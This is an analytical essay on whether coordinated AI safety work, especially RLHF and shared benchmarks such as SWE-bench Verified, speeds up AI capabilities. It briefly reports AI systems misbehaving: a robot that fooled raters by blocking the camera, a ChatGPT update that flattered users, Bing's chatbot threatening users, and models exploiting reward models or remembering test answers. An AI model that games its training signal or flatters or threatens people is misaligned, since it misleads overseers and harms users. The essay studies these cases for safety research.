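# Whether Coordination on AI Safety Speeds Up AI Capabilities, and How to Tell

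## What the question is and how coordination can speed AI up

Coordination on AI safety is when AI companies, independent evaluators, standards bodies and governments work together to make AI less dangerous. They run joint research projects, build shared tests, write technical standards, issue warnings about new models and sign agreements. Some of this work also makes AI more powerful sooner. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In 2017, researchers at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind jointly developed a way to train an AI system on people's choices between two behaviours. Their motive was largely safety, since people often cannot write down what they want from a machine as a formula. The method later made language models better at following instructions and declining harmful requests. It also made them much more useful and led to chatbots such as ChatGPT.

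Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that markets may supply too little safety, because a company that makes its models safer pays the whole cost while everyone, including its competitors, shares the benefit. This is an economic reason to do safety work together. They also describe a "safety-capability entanglement", in which some safety measures involve advancing what AI can do and others can be applied only with advanced AI. Sharing safety advances widely can therefore conflict with keeping dangerous abilities from spreading.

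### Terms

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, use "coordination" for parties that agree on a goal and then pursue it separately and in parallel, and "collaboration" for parties that pursue it jointly. The Seoul Ministerial Statement is coordination in this sense, because in it ministers from 27 countries and the EU affirmed a shared intent about how to develop and use AI. A joint testing exercise by the American and British AI Safety Institutes, government bodies that study and test AI models, is collaboration. Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that scholars have not settled on these usages. Their definition of coordination is too narrow for the question of speed, since a standard that ten companies adopt separately can hasten AI as much as a shared laboratory can. It is better to use "coordination"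 for both kinds and "collaboration" for the joint kind alone.

Capabilities are what an AI system can do, safely or not. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) focuses on *general* capabilities: accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems, and making a series of decisions in typical environments. A company can make a model easier to sell without improving any of these, for example by stopping it from insulting customers. Much of the disagreement about how much safety work speeds AI up comes from whether writers count such changes as capability gains.

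Hendrycks and Mazeika imagine a researcher who starts from model A and wants a better score on some measure of safety. Models B and C both score better, but B has the same general capability as A, while C has more. The extra capability in C is a *capability externality*, a gain that comes as a side effect of work meant to improve safety. They do not treat this gain as bad in itself, because a more intelligent system can avoid accidents more easily, though it can also do more damage if someone misuses it. C's better safety score therefore doesn't settle whether total risk went down. They advise researchers to measure the effects on both safety and general capability, and to aim for *differential progress*, meaning that safety advances faster relative to capabilities than it otherwise would.

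"Otherwise" refers to the *counterfactual*, what would have happened without the effort. If three other labs were about to publish the same technique, a joint project that published it first moved the date by perhaps a few weeks, and only those weeks count as speed-up caused by the project. Likewise, its safety benefit counts only to the extent that it wouldn't have happened anyway. An effort is *net safe* if it lowers total risk compared with the counterfactual, after counting any speed-up. An effort can therefore add to capabilities and still be net safe, though this definition alone doesn't provide formal criteria for deciding which efforts qualify.

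### Five routes to faster capabilities

A technique meant to make a model safer may also make it more capable. Training on user preferences tends to raise general capability because, as Hendrycks and Mazeika observe, users prefer smarter models. Another of their examples is truthfulness, which they split into accuracy, calibration (being as confident as one's record warrants) and honesty. Accuracy is a general capability by any definition, so if two labs pool their methods for making models truthful, both may end up with models that are mainly more accurate.

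Shared tests speed up research by giving researchers a common goal. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend building good benchmarks for safety because they make a research goal concrete and draw many researchers to it. Benchmarks work just as well for other goals. An evaluator that publishes hard programming tasks to watch for dangerous autonomy also gives every lab a programming score to try to improve.

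Information about a danger often reveals what is possible. A lab that warns the public that its new model can break into well-defended computers also tells its competitors that such a model can be built and who is ahead. Those competitors then spend less effort doubting that it can be done and can raise money for the attempt more easily. Bucknall and colleagues describe a related fear among governments: a leading country may hold back from joint safety research because the results, or the access that comes with the project, could help a rival catch up. A rival catching up does not by itself advance the frontier, but a closer race may.

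Common rules and mutual trust remove obstacles to using AI and investing in it, and they can do this without changing a model. Suppose companies agree on a security standard for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Banks that had been waiting for a standard can then start buying agents, and their money helps pay for the next generation of models. Safety research has the same effect when it fixes the failures that keep a product off the market. It may also speed up capabilities research directly through progress on *alignment*, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on how AI might pass from human-level ability to superintelligence, suggests that unsolved alignment problems may slow capability development because developers cannot make good use of uncontrollable systems for automated research.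 If so, solving those problems would speed it up.

If safety work makes deployment more likely, it can also cause harm. Suppose a developer will release a system once it puts the chance of disaster below 5 percent, while the public would reasonably insist on 0.1 percent. Safety research then lowers the chance from 10 percent to 4. The system is less than half as dangerous, but because it is now in use, the public's risk from it has risen from zero to 4 percent. These figures are invented, but the gap between the two thresholds is realistic, because the developer keeps the profits while the public would bear most of the damage. The effect of safety work also depends on how systems fail. If danger shrinks steadily with each improvement, safety work on a system that would have been released anyway is plainly good. If a system behaves well in small matters until it is powerful enough to fail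 catastrophically, partial safety work mostly raises confidence in the system without making it much safer.

Hendrycks and Mazeika considered the objection that safety work creates a false sense of safety and so leads to earlier deployment. They replied that many companies clearly had no credible safety effort, and some had no safety team, but that the field should watch for this problem later. That reply was easier to make in 2022 than it is now. Perhaps a better reply is that the same reasoning, taken alone, would also rule out public discussion of AI risk, since that draws attention and money to AI too. Few people conclude that nobody should discuss it.

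A forum essay, *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, raises a similar worry, but about safety methods that slow labs down. Its premises are that labs with better AI improve faster and that labs with higher safety standards improve more slowly. Without regulation, it argues, cautious labs adopt new safety methods and fall behind, so the leading lab tends to be a reckless one. This argument doesn't apply to RLHF, which helped labs enough that they adopted it without being compelled. A single technique is therefore unlikely to raise both worries at once. When a safety method does slow labs down, a rule that binds every lab removes much of the problem the essay describes, which is a point in favour of coordination.

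The last way coordination can speed AI up is by first slowing it down, which can create an *overhang*. This is a stock of unused means of progress, such as computing power, that builds up during a slowdown and allows a jump afterwards. If labs stop training new models for six months while the chip factories keep running, the first model they train afterwards can be much larger. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines this effect in the run-up to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In its model, a lab at full speed spends half its computing power on capability research and 5 percent on safety research, and the run-up lasts 18 months. A lab that slows down or pauses reaches each later level of capability with more computing power than it would otherwise have had, but its safety research can continue during the pause. An overhang can therefore undo part of the delay, but it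 would make the slowdown worthless only if it also cancelled the value of the safety work done in the meantime.

Labs and governments may not be able to arrange such a slowdown. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is fairly pessimistic about it, more so between countries than within one, though it sees some leverage in frontier AI's dependence on large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues for starting with domestic rules, partly because a slower American frontier would slow China too.

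### Why speed bears on safety

Faster capability progress is a safety concern because it leaves less time for other things, most obviously safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. They learn less from each generation, so they know less about safety when AI reaches any given level of capability. Competition makes this worse by drawing people and computing power into capability work.

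Even if better AI speeds up safety research, safety may still fall behind capabilities. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) accepts that automating AI research could speed up both, but warns that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure. An AI system can run thousands of experiments to improve a clear score, but there is no such score for whether a model will deceive us next year. The paper also warns that offensive abilities, such as breaking into other people's computers, could arrive before the defences against them, and that human institutions may not speed up as AI progress does.

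In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He writes that AI models could barely write a sensible line of code four years earlier, and now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies. By September 2026 he had concluded that spending on risk prevention was not enough. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for *pacing*, which means deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than is possible, without stopping, so that prevention can keep up.

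Slower development is still not automatically safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) separates two kinds of hazard. One grows with each month that a model of a given capability exists, and the other with each step up in capability, however long it takes. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the resulting tradeoff. At a slower pace, the world has more safety knowledge when it reaches each level of capability, but it spends more months at that level.

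In a simplified calculation, suppose a slowdown multiplies the time spent at some level by *m*, and the extra safety research reduces the hazard to a fraction *r* of its original value. The hazard from each step up is then multiplied by *r*, so any useful research lowers it. The total hazard that accumulates over the months at that level is multiplied by *r* × *m*, so it falls only if *r* is less than 1/*m*. If the time doubles, for example, this total falls only if the added research more than halves the monthly hazard.

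No one knows whether it would. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* says that nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes. Estimates of the danger also vary widely. Hendrycks and Mazeika cited some single-digit percentages for the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century. The AI Futures Project, in a worked example that *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* uses, puts the probability of irreversibly losing control of AI at 75 percent over a single full-speed run-up. Someone who believes the 75 percent figure will give up a great deal for a few months' delay.

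### The case for going faster

Delaying AI can also harm people. Amodei argues for pacing even though he expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he notes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He also fears that if careful developers hold back altogether, they will leave the technology to authoritarian governments.

Safer systems may also be better than the unsafe ones they replace. People already rely on AI, and much of the harm it does comes from ordinary mistakes, which more reliable models make less often. A rule against all safety work that improves products would forbid some of the most practical safety work and might delay AI progress only slightly. This argument is strong when the danger is error, but much weaker when the danger is a system that competently pursues harmful goals, because a less capable system could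 not have carried them out.

Leaders of frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, add that safety research needs capable models. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in 2023 that talking about safety and capabilities separately is a false dichotomy, and Anthropic said that a major reason it exists is the need to do safety research on frontier systems. A 2026 analysis, *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI*, checked the claim against 477 papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025. A language model used a written rubric to score each one on how much its central result depended on frontier models.

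| How far the central result depended on strong models | All scored work | Most-cited quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Needed no model, or only models behind the frontier | 64.4% | 44.8% |
| Stronger models helped but were not necessary | 32.9% | 47.9% |
| Needed a frontier model | 2.7% | 7.3% |

Dependence on stronger models was highest in work on evaluations and lowest in theory, where none of the 43 papers even benefited much from them. Safety research as a whole evidently does not have to wait for the next model, though better models often help, and help influential work more. The analysis is descriptive and does not estimate the effects of faster capability progress. A record of published work also cannot show what researchers would have found with models they did not have.

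### Three claims that need different evidence

People often switch between three meanings of "safety and capabilities go together." It can mean that safety and capability scores rise together, that safety work causes capability gains, or that those gains outweigh the safety benefit.

It is easiest to check whether safety and capability scores rise together. Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted image-recognition models by their accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and by how well they detected anomalies, or inputs unlike anything in their training. Among ordinary models, the more accurate ones were also better at detecting anomalies, but it was possible to improve detection without changing accuracy much. A correlation like this doesn't show which way the causation runs. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, improves both accuracy and several measures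 of robustness, so in that case general progress raises the safety score. The lab leaders' argument about needing strong models is also about capabilities helping safety, so neither example is evidence that safety work speeds up capabilities.

To show that safety work causes capability gains, one has to say what would have happened without it. The useful historical evidence is who adopted a technique and when, what rivals were already trying, and how a model performs with and without it. RLHF clearly improved products, but it is unclear whether the industry would have taken a few months or a few years to reach something equivalent.

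The claim that the capability gains outweigh the safety benefit is a judgment about total risk, so both effects must be measured in the same unit. Two people can agree that a joint project brought useful AI forward by six months and still disagree about whether it was a mistake, because one thinks safety researchers would have done little with those months and the other thinks they would have done a lot. The project's history can't settle that disagreement without a measurement of how much a month of safety research reduces risk.

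## Learning from human feedback: a joint safety project that made products

Six researchers published the joint work on RLHF in June 2017: Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei of OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg of DeepMind. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) explained that DeepMind was working with a competitor because safety research has to be open and collaborative for the best practices to spread widely. RLHF did spread, and since ChatGPT's success people who work on AI safety have argued about whether the project was a mistake.

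In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward and gradually learns to act in ways that earn more. That works for a video game, which has a score. But an engineer can write only a rough formula for how well an egg has been scrambled, and the system may maximise the formula and ruin the egg. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) linked this difficulty to the wider problem of alignment. It focused on tasks where a person can recognise good behaviour but not demonstrate it.

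"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" cites more than a dozen earlier papers on learning from human judgments and follows the same basic approach as two of them, from 2012 and 2014. It scaled the method up to modern neural networks and much harder tasks, while keeping the amount of human time practical for a lab. Other labs could have read the same earlier papers and tried the same thing, which matters for judging what the collaboration changed.

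### How the method works

A person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A separate neural network, the *reward model*, learns to predict these choices. It gives each clip a score, and the scores determine how likely the person is to prefer clip A to clip B:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

Here a and b are the total scores of the two clips, and exp(a) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power a. If clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1, the predicted chance that the person picks A is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73 percent. Training then widens the gap between the scores slightly if the person picks A, or narrows it with a correction almost three times as strong if the person picks B. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73 percent. Chess ratings work similarly. Christiano and colleagues also assumed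 that people choose at random a tenth of the time, which kept one careless click from distorting the scores too much.

The system then trains by ordinary reinforcement learning, using the reward model's score instead of a game's score. As its behaviour improves, people compare new clips, and the reward model improves too.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour of one person's time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, which they said produced a less elegant backflip. The method reached superhuman scores in Enduro, a driving game, but failed completely in a couple of other games.

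In one failure, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The robot had done what the training rewarded, which was to look right to the raters. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that helped the raters judge depth. Such a trick is much harder to notice when the output is a long legal argument or a large computer program.

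### From backflips to ChatGPT

Christiano tried the method on a language model in mid-2017, but the results weren't promising enough to continue. Geoffrey Irving, who had joined OpenAI that year, built a larger team for it in 2018, and the team finished its first project on language models in 2019. A follow-up project on summarising text was close to a product OpenAI could sell.

The product was InstructGPT. It was built from GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to predict the next word of internet text, so it could continue a prompt without answering it. Leike, who had by then moved to OpenAI, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might bring up the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang.

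Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step, *supervised fine-tuning*, used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, and a reward model learned from these with the formula above.
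3. The language model trained by reinforcement learning to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

The third step included a penalty for drifting too far from the imitation-trained model. Without one, a language model can learn to produce odd answers that the reward model scores too highly. The researchers also mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text, because RLHF on its own had made the model worse at several standard tests of reading and translation. This recovered most of the loss, which they called an "alignment tax".

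To test the result, contractors compared the models' answers to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training. They preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. Between models of equal size, the preferences were as follows, with margins of error between 2 and 4 points.

| What 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT competed against | How often raters preferred InstructGPT |
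|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning only | 73% |
| GPT-3 trained on FLAN, a public set of instruction tasks | 78% |
| GPT-3 trained on T0, another such set | 79% |

These figures measure how useful the raters found the answers, and they don't show that the small model knew more than the large one. The contractors classified more than half of the prompts as open-ended writing or brainstorming, and less than a fifth as questions or sorting tasks with a definite answer. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described the training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2 percent of the computing power and data of pretraining. RLHF therefore added little to general capabilities as Hendrycks and Mazeika define them, but it made the models much more useful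 to customers. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that aligning existing models was at that point a better investment than training larger ones.

The safety gains were more modest. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT made up facts in 21 percent of answers, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It produced about a quarter less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respect, no less without that request, and much more when the prompt asked for toxicity. It was also no less biased. These results follow from the training, in which Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to put helpfulness first, even when a request might be harmful. OpenAI made InstructGPT the default model for its paying developers in January 2022 and said this was the first time it had applied its alignment research to a product.

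ChatGPT followed on 30 November 2022. OpenAI trained it with the same methods as InstructGPT, adding conversations in which contractors played both user and assistant (OpenAI, 2022). The underlying model had finished its main training early that year, and similar models had been on sale to developers for most of the year. ChatGPT was free, and anyone could use it from a web page. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

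Competitors reacted within weeks. According to SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI's chatbot* (2022), Google was massively expanding its efforts to catch up. Three years later, Sam Altman was alarmed by Google's Gemini 3, according to Goldman (2025), who also recalls Google's earlier "Code Red" over ChatGPT.

### How much time did it cost?

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano defended his work on RLHF and early language models. He made what he called a wild guess that his work between 2017 and 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is a little over four days.

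His argument for such a small number rests mostly on what would have happened without the work. Safety researchers were a small part of the field and weren't trying to speed it up. RLHF mattered little to revenue while he was working on it. Training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and companies had cruder fixes for the most obvious problems. RLHF would matter more as models improved, but by then other people would have had a strong incentive to develop it, and he never thought the industry might fail to think of it.

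The most detailed reply came from a critic who found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. The critic argued that RLHF was almost the only important difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft that added about $10 billion in AI investment. Christiano called that figure unreasonable. But the critic was using a very broad definition of AI investment, which put the 2023 total at $200 billion to $500 billion. Ten billion is 2 to 5 percent of that, and once the definition was clear, Christiano said he could probably accept an increase of that size.

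Christiano and the critic ended up closer than they began. Christiano estimated that if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. The critic estimated eight to sixteen weeks, because the money ChatGPT drew in would go more directly into building general AI than most AI spending does, and because there was some chance of a far larger effect on competition.

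None of these figures measures the effect of the 2017 collaboration. Christiano's few days cover his own work over four years, and the estimates in weeks cover the release of one product, ChatGPT. To estimate the collaboration's effect from the product's, one has to multiply by the share of ChatGPT's impact that came from RLHF. The critic put that share at half or more, and half of eight to sixteen weeks is four to eight. Then one has to subtract the time that would have been lost anyway because someone else would have developed a version of the method. The result is only as reliable as these inputs, which are all guesses by well-informed people.

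A count of weeks also leaves out the critic's larger worry that Google and Microsoft had both become serious competitors. Both are huge companies, and the critic thought they were less careful than the labs then in the lead and might make regulation harder. Another participant in the discussion thought their entry could help regulation, because large companies often welcome rules that burden smaller ones more, and because sudden advances alarm the public. There has been plenty of competition since then, but some of it would have come without ChatGPT.

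Christiano thought there was a better case against safety researchers for helping to train large language models at all than for developing RLHF. Amodei has since confirmed that the safety team he started at OpenAI did some of the early work on scaling up language models, partly because the team thought forecasts of AI progress would help people take safety seriously. If that work made GPT-3 arrive sooner, it may well have advanced capabilities more than RLHF did, and an estimate of RLHF's effect alone would leave it out.

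### Would the labs have found another way?

The best controlled evidence is the comparison with supervised fine-tuning in the table. Raters preferred the RLHF model to the imitation-trained model 73 percent of the time, but the imitation-trained model was still clearly better than plain GPT-3. A company without RLHF could have sold a worse but still useful model, and OpenAI did sell one. VentureBeat (2022) reported that an earlier OpenAI model, davinci-002, learned from human demonstrations and highly rated samples, and that its successor, which used RLHF, handled complex instructions better and wrote better long answers. Christiano described the difference between them as modest.

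Google was already working on the problem. In 2021, before the InstructGPT paper, its researchers published FLAN, which taught a model to follow instructions without human preferences. FLAN did poorly in OpenAI's comparison, but Ouyang and colleagues blamed its training tasks, which they thought were too narrow and too unlike what customers wanted. A rich company can fix that by paying people to write better examples. Google also had LaMDA, a conversational model trained without RLHF, which it had not released to the general public.

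Critics have two good answers. The first is that there is little sign that anybody had reached RLHF independently by late 2022. Apart from OpenAI, the main example of a lab using it was Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI. DeepMind described an RLHF chatbot called Sparrow that September, but one of its senior authors was Irving, who had run the OpenAI team. Christiano replied that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, was a specialist in reinforcement learning who had turned to language models after GPT-3 and would obviously have tried something like RLHF. The critic pointed out that Schulman had safety motives too.

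The critic's other answer is that average quality doesn't show what matters to a company deciding whether to launch. A chatbot that is nearly as good as an RLHF-trained one on typical questions can still be unsellable if it occasionally threatens users. In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine that soon threatened users, and the critic took this as showing what happens without RLHF. The Bing chatbot is weaker evidence than it looks, because outsiders were guessing at how Microsoft had trained it. Others in the discussion noted that it repeated itself more than older imitation-trained models did, which points to careless training. It could also read web pages that users had written to provoke it. Still, RLHF probably helps more with the worst answers than with average ones, because people can mark down a bad answer that no demonstration would have included.

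Without RLHF, a popular chatbot would probably still have arrived within about a year of when ChatGPT did. The underlying model existed, imitation worked tolerably well, and at least one competitor had a working system it was reluctant to release. Capabilities would have been delayed less than products, since labs were already training larger models and GPT-4 had finished its main training before ChatGPT came out. Christiano adds that some of the lost time would have been made up later, because people would have kept underestimating language models and investment would have risen more abruptly once they realized their mistake.

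### What safety got in return

One commenter argued to Christiano that his work on RLHF made no difference if others would have developed it anyway, and did harm by advancing capabilities if they wouldn't have. Christiano rejected both claims. He said that in most of science, the main effect anyone has is to make something happen sooner, and that a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the benefits.

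The benefit he saw was an early start on harder problems. Researchers could not study how training on human judgments fails until somebody had made it work. Before 2017, he recalled, most researchers he spoke to thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they had little interest in what would go wrong with it later. More ambitious proposals use the same parts. In *debate*, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides to help a person judge a question too difficult to judge alone, and the systems learn from that person's verdicts.

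But he also conceded the most damaging point in the exchange. He had expected debate and similar methods to start giving interesting results on fairly small language models, and he underestimated the size needed by a factor of about a hundred. Most of the follow-up work did poorly even on GPT-3. Safety researchers could therefore have left RLHF to the product teams and spent those years on something that worked at a smaller scale. If so, the early start helped less than he had hoped, although the experience of building such systems probably still had some value.

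Some critics also feared that RLHF would hide problems by teaching models to stop showing them. Christiano answered that researchers can still train models without it, and can use it to create failures on purpose, for instance by giving a capable model a rater who is easy to fool. That does make the failures easier to study, but it doesn't make a company more likely to look for them in a product that seems well behaved.

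Hardly anyone involved thought the method would be enough for much more capable systems. Leike, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that he did not think RLHF would scale. He was then helping to start a team at OpenAI to find something that would. The robot hand had exposed the problem. Training on human approval teaches a system what people approve of, and people can't reliably judge work they don't understand. The problem can also arise with simple work. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it flattered users and encouraged bad ideas. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and afterwards said this had probably contributed.

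RLHF had become cheaper by then. Anthropic had replaced many of the human comparisons with an AI model's judgments based on written principles. Researchers at Stanford had shown how to use the preference formula to train a language model directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model.

Meanwhile, the largest gains in capability were coming from reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with a known answer and programs that must pass tests. By 2025 the leading labs were putting much more effort into this kind of training. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed description of its training method with its R1 model in January 2025. Its researchers avoided a learned reward model for the main reasoning stage, because a system in a long training run finds ways to exploit one. They added preference-based rewards near the end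 to make the model helpful and harmless.

This change supports Christiano in one respect, because the later jump in mathematics and programming did not depend on human preferences. It also suggests a drawback of RLHF that the 2023 debate barely considered. A lab that has learned to train a language model against a reward model has most of the machinery it needs to train one against an automatic checker. The RLHF teams built and tested that machinery years before anyone used it this way. It is unclear how much time this saved, since labs had long experience of reinforcement learning in games and would have had a strong incentive to build the machinery by 2024 anyway.

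## Shared benchmarks: ImageNet, SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath

A benchmark supplies both tasks and an automatic way to check the results. AI researchers competed on shared benchmarks long before anyone used them to watch for danger, so there is a lot of history on how benchmarks affect the speed of a field. Most of it suggests that they speed up progress, though it's hard to say by how much.

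### The common task method

In the *common task method*, organisers publish a dataset with the correct answers, set a scoring rule, and let anyone compete. They normally score entries on a second, unpublished set of questions, so that nobody can win by memorising answers. DARPA, the American military's research agency, spread the method in the mid-1980s through its work on speech recognition. Funders had grown wary of that field because its results were hard to compare and easy to exaggerate. With a common score, they could see which teams were improving, and the teams could see which ideas to copy.

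ImageNet became the best-known example. From 2010 its creators ran a yearly contest in which programs learned from about 1.2 million labelled photographs and then sorted new ones into 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses per photograph, and the error rate was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong.

| Year | Winner's error rate |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% |
| 2011 | 25.8% |
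| 2012 | 16.4% |
| 2013 | 11.7% |
| 2014 | 6.7% |
| 2015 | 3.6% |

A person who practised the task got about 5 percent wrong. The big drop in the error rate in 2012 came from a neural network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built at the University of Toronto. Many vision researchers had considered neural networks a dead end, but within two years almost every serious entrant was using them. Researchers probably would not have switched so quickly without a common score.

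Every team in the 2012 ImageNet contest had the same test, but the runner-up's error rate was about 26 percent, no better than the previous year's winner. A year of competition had led to very little improvement for teams without the winning Toronto team's method. That method needed fast graphics chips and far more labelled photographs than earlier collections contained. ImageNet provided both the data and the contest, so we can't tell from its history which mattered more.

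CASP, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, has run every two years since 1994. Laboratories give the organisers the chemical sequences of proteins whose shapes they have measured but not yet published, and entrants predict the shapes. The main score runs from 0 to 100:

GDT = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

P1 is the percentage of the protein's building blocks that the prediction places within 1 ångström (a ten-millionth of a millimetre) of the right position. P2, P4 and P8 are the percentages within 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. A prediction that scores about 90 is roughly as good as a laboratory measurement.

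On the hardest proteins, the best teams typically scored about 40 or less in the decade up to 2016. DeepMind's AlphaFold reached nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached 87 in 2020. CASP had run for 24 years before scores first jumped sharply, when a rich company used modern neural networks, specialised chips and a public database of well over 100,000 known structures. The contest probably helped attract DeepMind. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has said he looks for scientific problems with a clear measure to optimise and plenty of data.

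Neither history has a control group, which would be a second field with the same data, chips and money but no agreed score. A cautious reading is that a shared test helps a good idea spread quickly but does less to produce it. That is still worrying for AI today, because the leading labs already have the chips and the money.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, which researchers at Princeton University and elsewhere released in October 2023, tests whether a model can repair real software. Each task starts from a problem that someone reported on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and that a programmer later fixed. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix. To solve the task, the model must edit the code to pass all the checks in two automated groups, neither of which it has seen. The code failed the first group before the human fix and passed it afterwards,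 so these checks show whether the problem is gone. The code passed the second group both before and after, so those checks show whether the model broke something else.

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench in its Preparedness Framework, the company's procedure for monitoring catastrophic risks, which treated the ability to do software engineering without help as a key part of its "Medium" level of risk from autonomous models. But many of the benchmark's tasks were unfair. One required the model to reproduce the exact wording of a warning message that programmers had agreed on in a discussion it could not see. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explained that such tasks made models look less capable than they were. This could lead OpenAI to underestimate the risk.

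OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators asked 93 software developers to screen 1,699 tasks. Three of them judged each task, and a serious objection from any one was enough to remove it. This eliminated 68.3 percent of the tasks. OpenAI chose 500 of the rest and released them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. Its model GPT-4o solved 33.2 percent of them, while the same model solved 16 percent of the original test. Later scores rose at least in large part because the models improved.

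| Date | Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 33.2% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 49.0% |
| December 2024 | o3 (OpenAI) | 71.7% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 74.9% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 80.9% |

These numbers are not strictly comparable, because companies used different software around their models and sometimes left tasks out. *SWE-bench Verified*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that GPT-5's result covers only 477 of the 500 tasks. If GPT-5 had failed the other 23, its score would have been 71.5 percent, about the same as o3's. These details rarely mattered in launch announcements, where the score had become a standard selling point.

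On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, and advised other developers to stop too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that many of the tasks were still unfair. Engineers re-examined 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 percent), or 16 percent of the whole test. A model that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score 84 percent, so the best models were already near the ceiling.

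The second reason is contamination, meaning that models had seen the tasks during training. OpenAI used one of its models to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. Each could recite the human fix or details of the problem description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the hidden checks required a setting that the task description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes.

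OpenAI warned in 2024 that contamination of SWE-bench Verified was likely, since the tasks came from public code. It now recommends a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, on which it found fewer and milder cases of contamination. Epoch AI still lists SWE-bench Verified but labels it "Flawed".

### From warning to target

A public ranking rewards higher scores, and on SWE-bench people could raise their scores without a better model. On an easier version of the test, GPT-4 scored 2.7 percent with an early *scaffold*, the software that lets a model search files and edit code, and 28.3 percent with a later one. Because the model was the same, larger training runs can't explain the tenfold gain, which makes this perhaps the clearest evidence that work on the test sped up progress. However, some of the gain may have come from tuning scaffolds to the test's peculiarities, and companies selling coding tools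 would have improved their scaffolds anyway.

The tasks are also easy to imitate. Almost any well-tested software project can supply similar ones, so a lab can benefit from the format without training on the 500 test tasks. In 2025, members of the SWE-bench team published SWE-smith, a method that plants bugs in working code, and used it to make about 50,000 training tasks from 128 projects.

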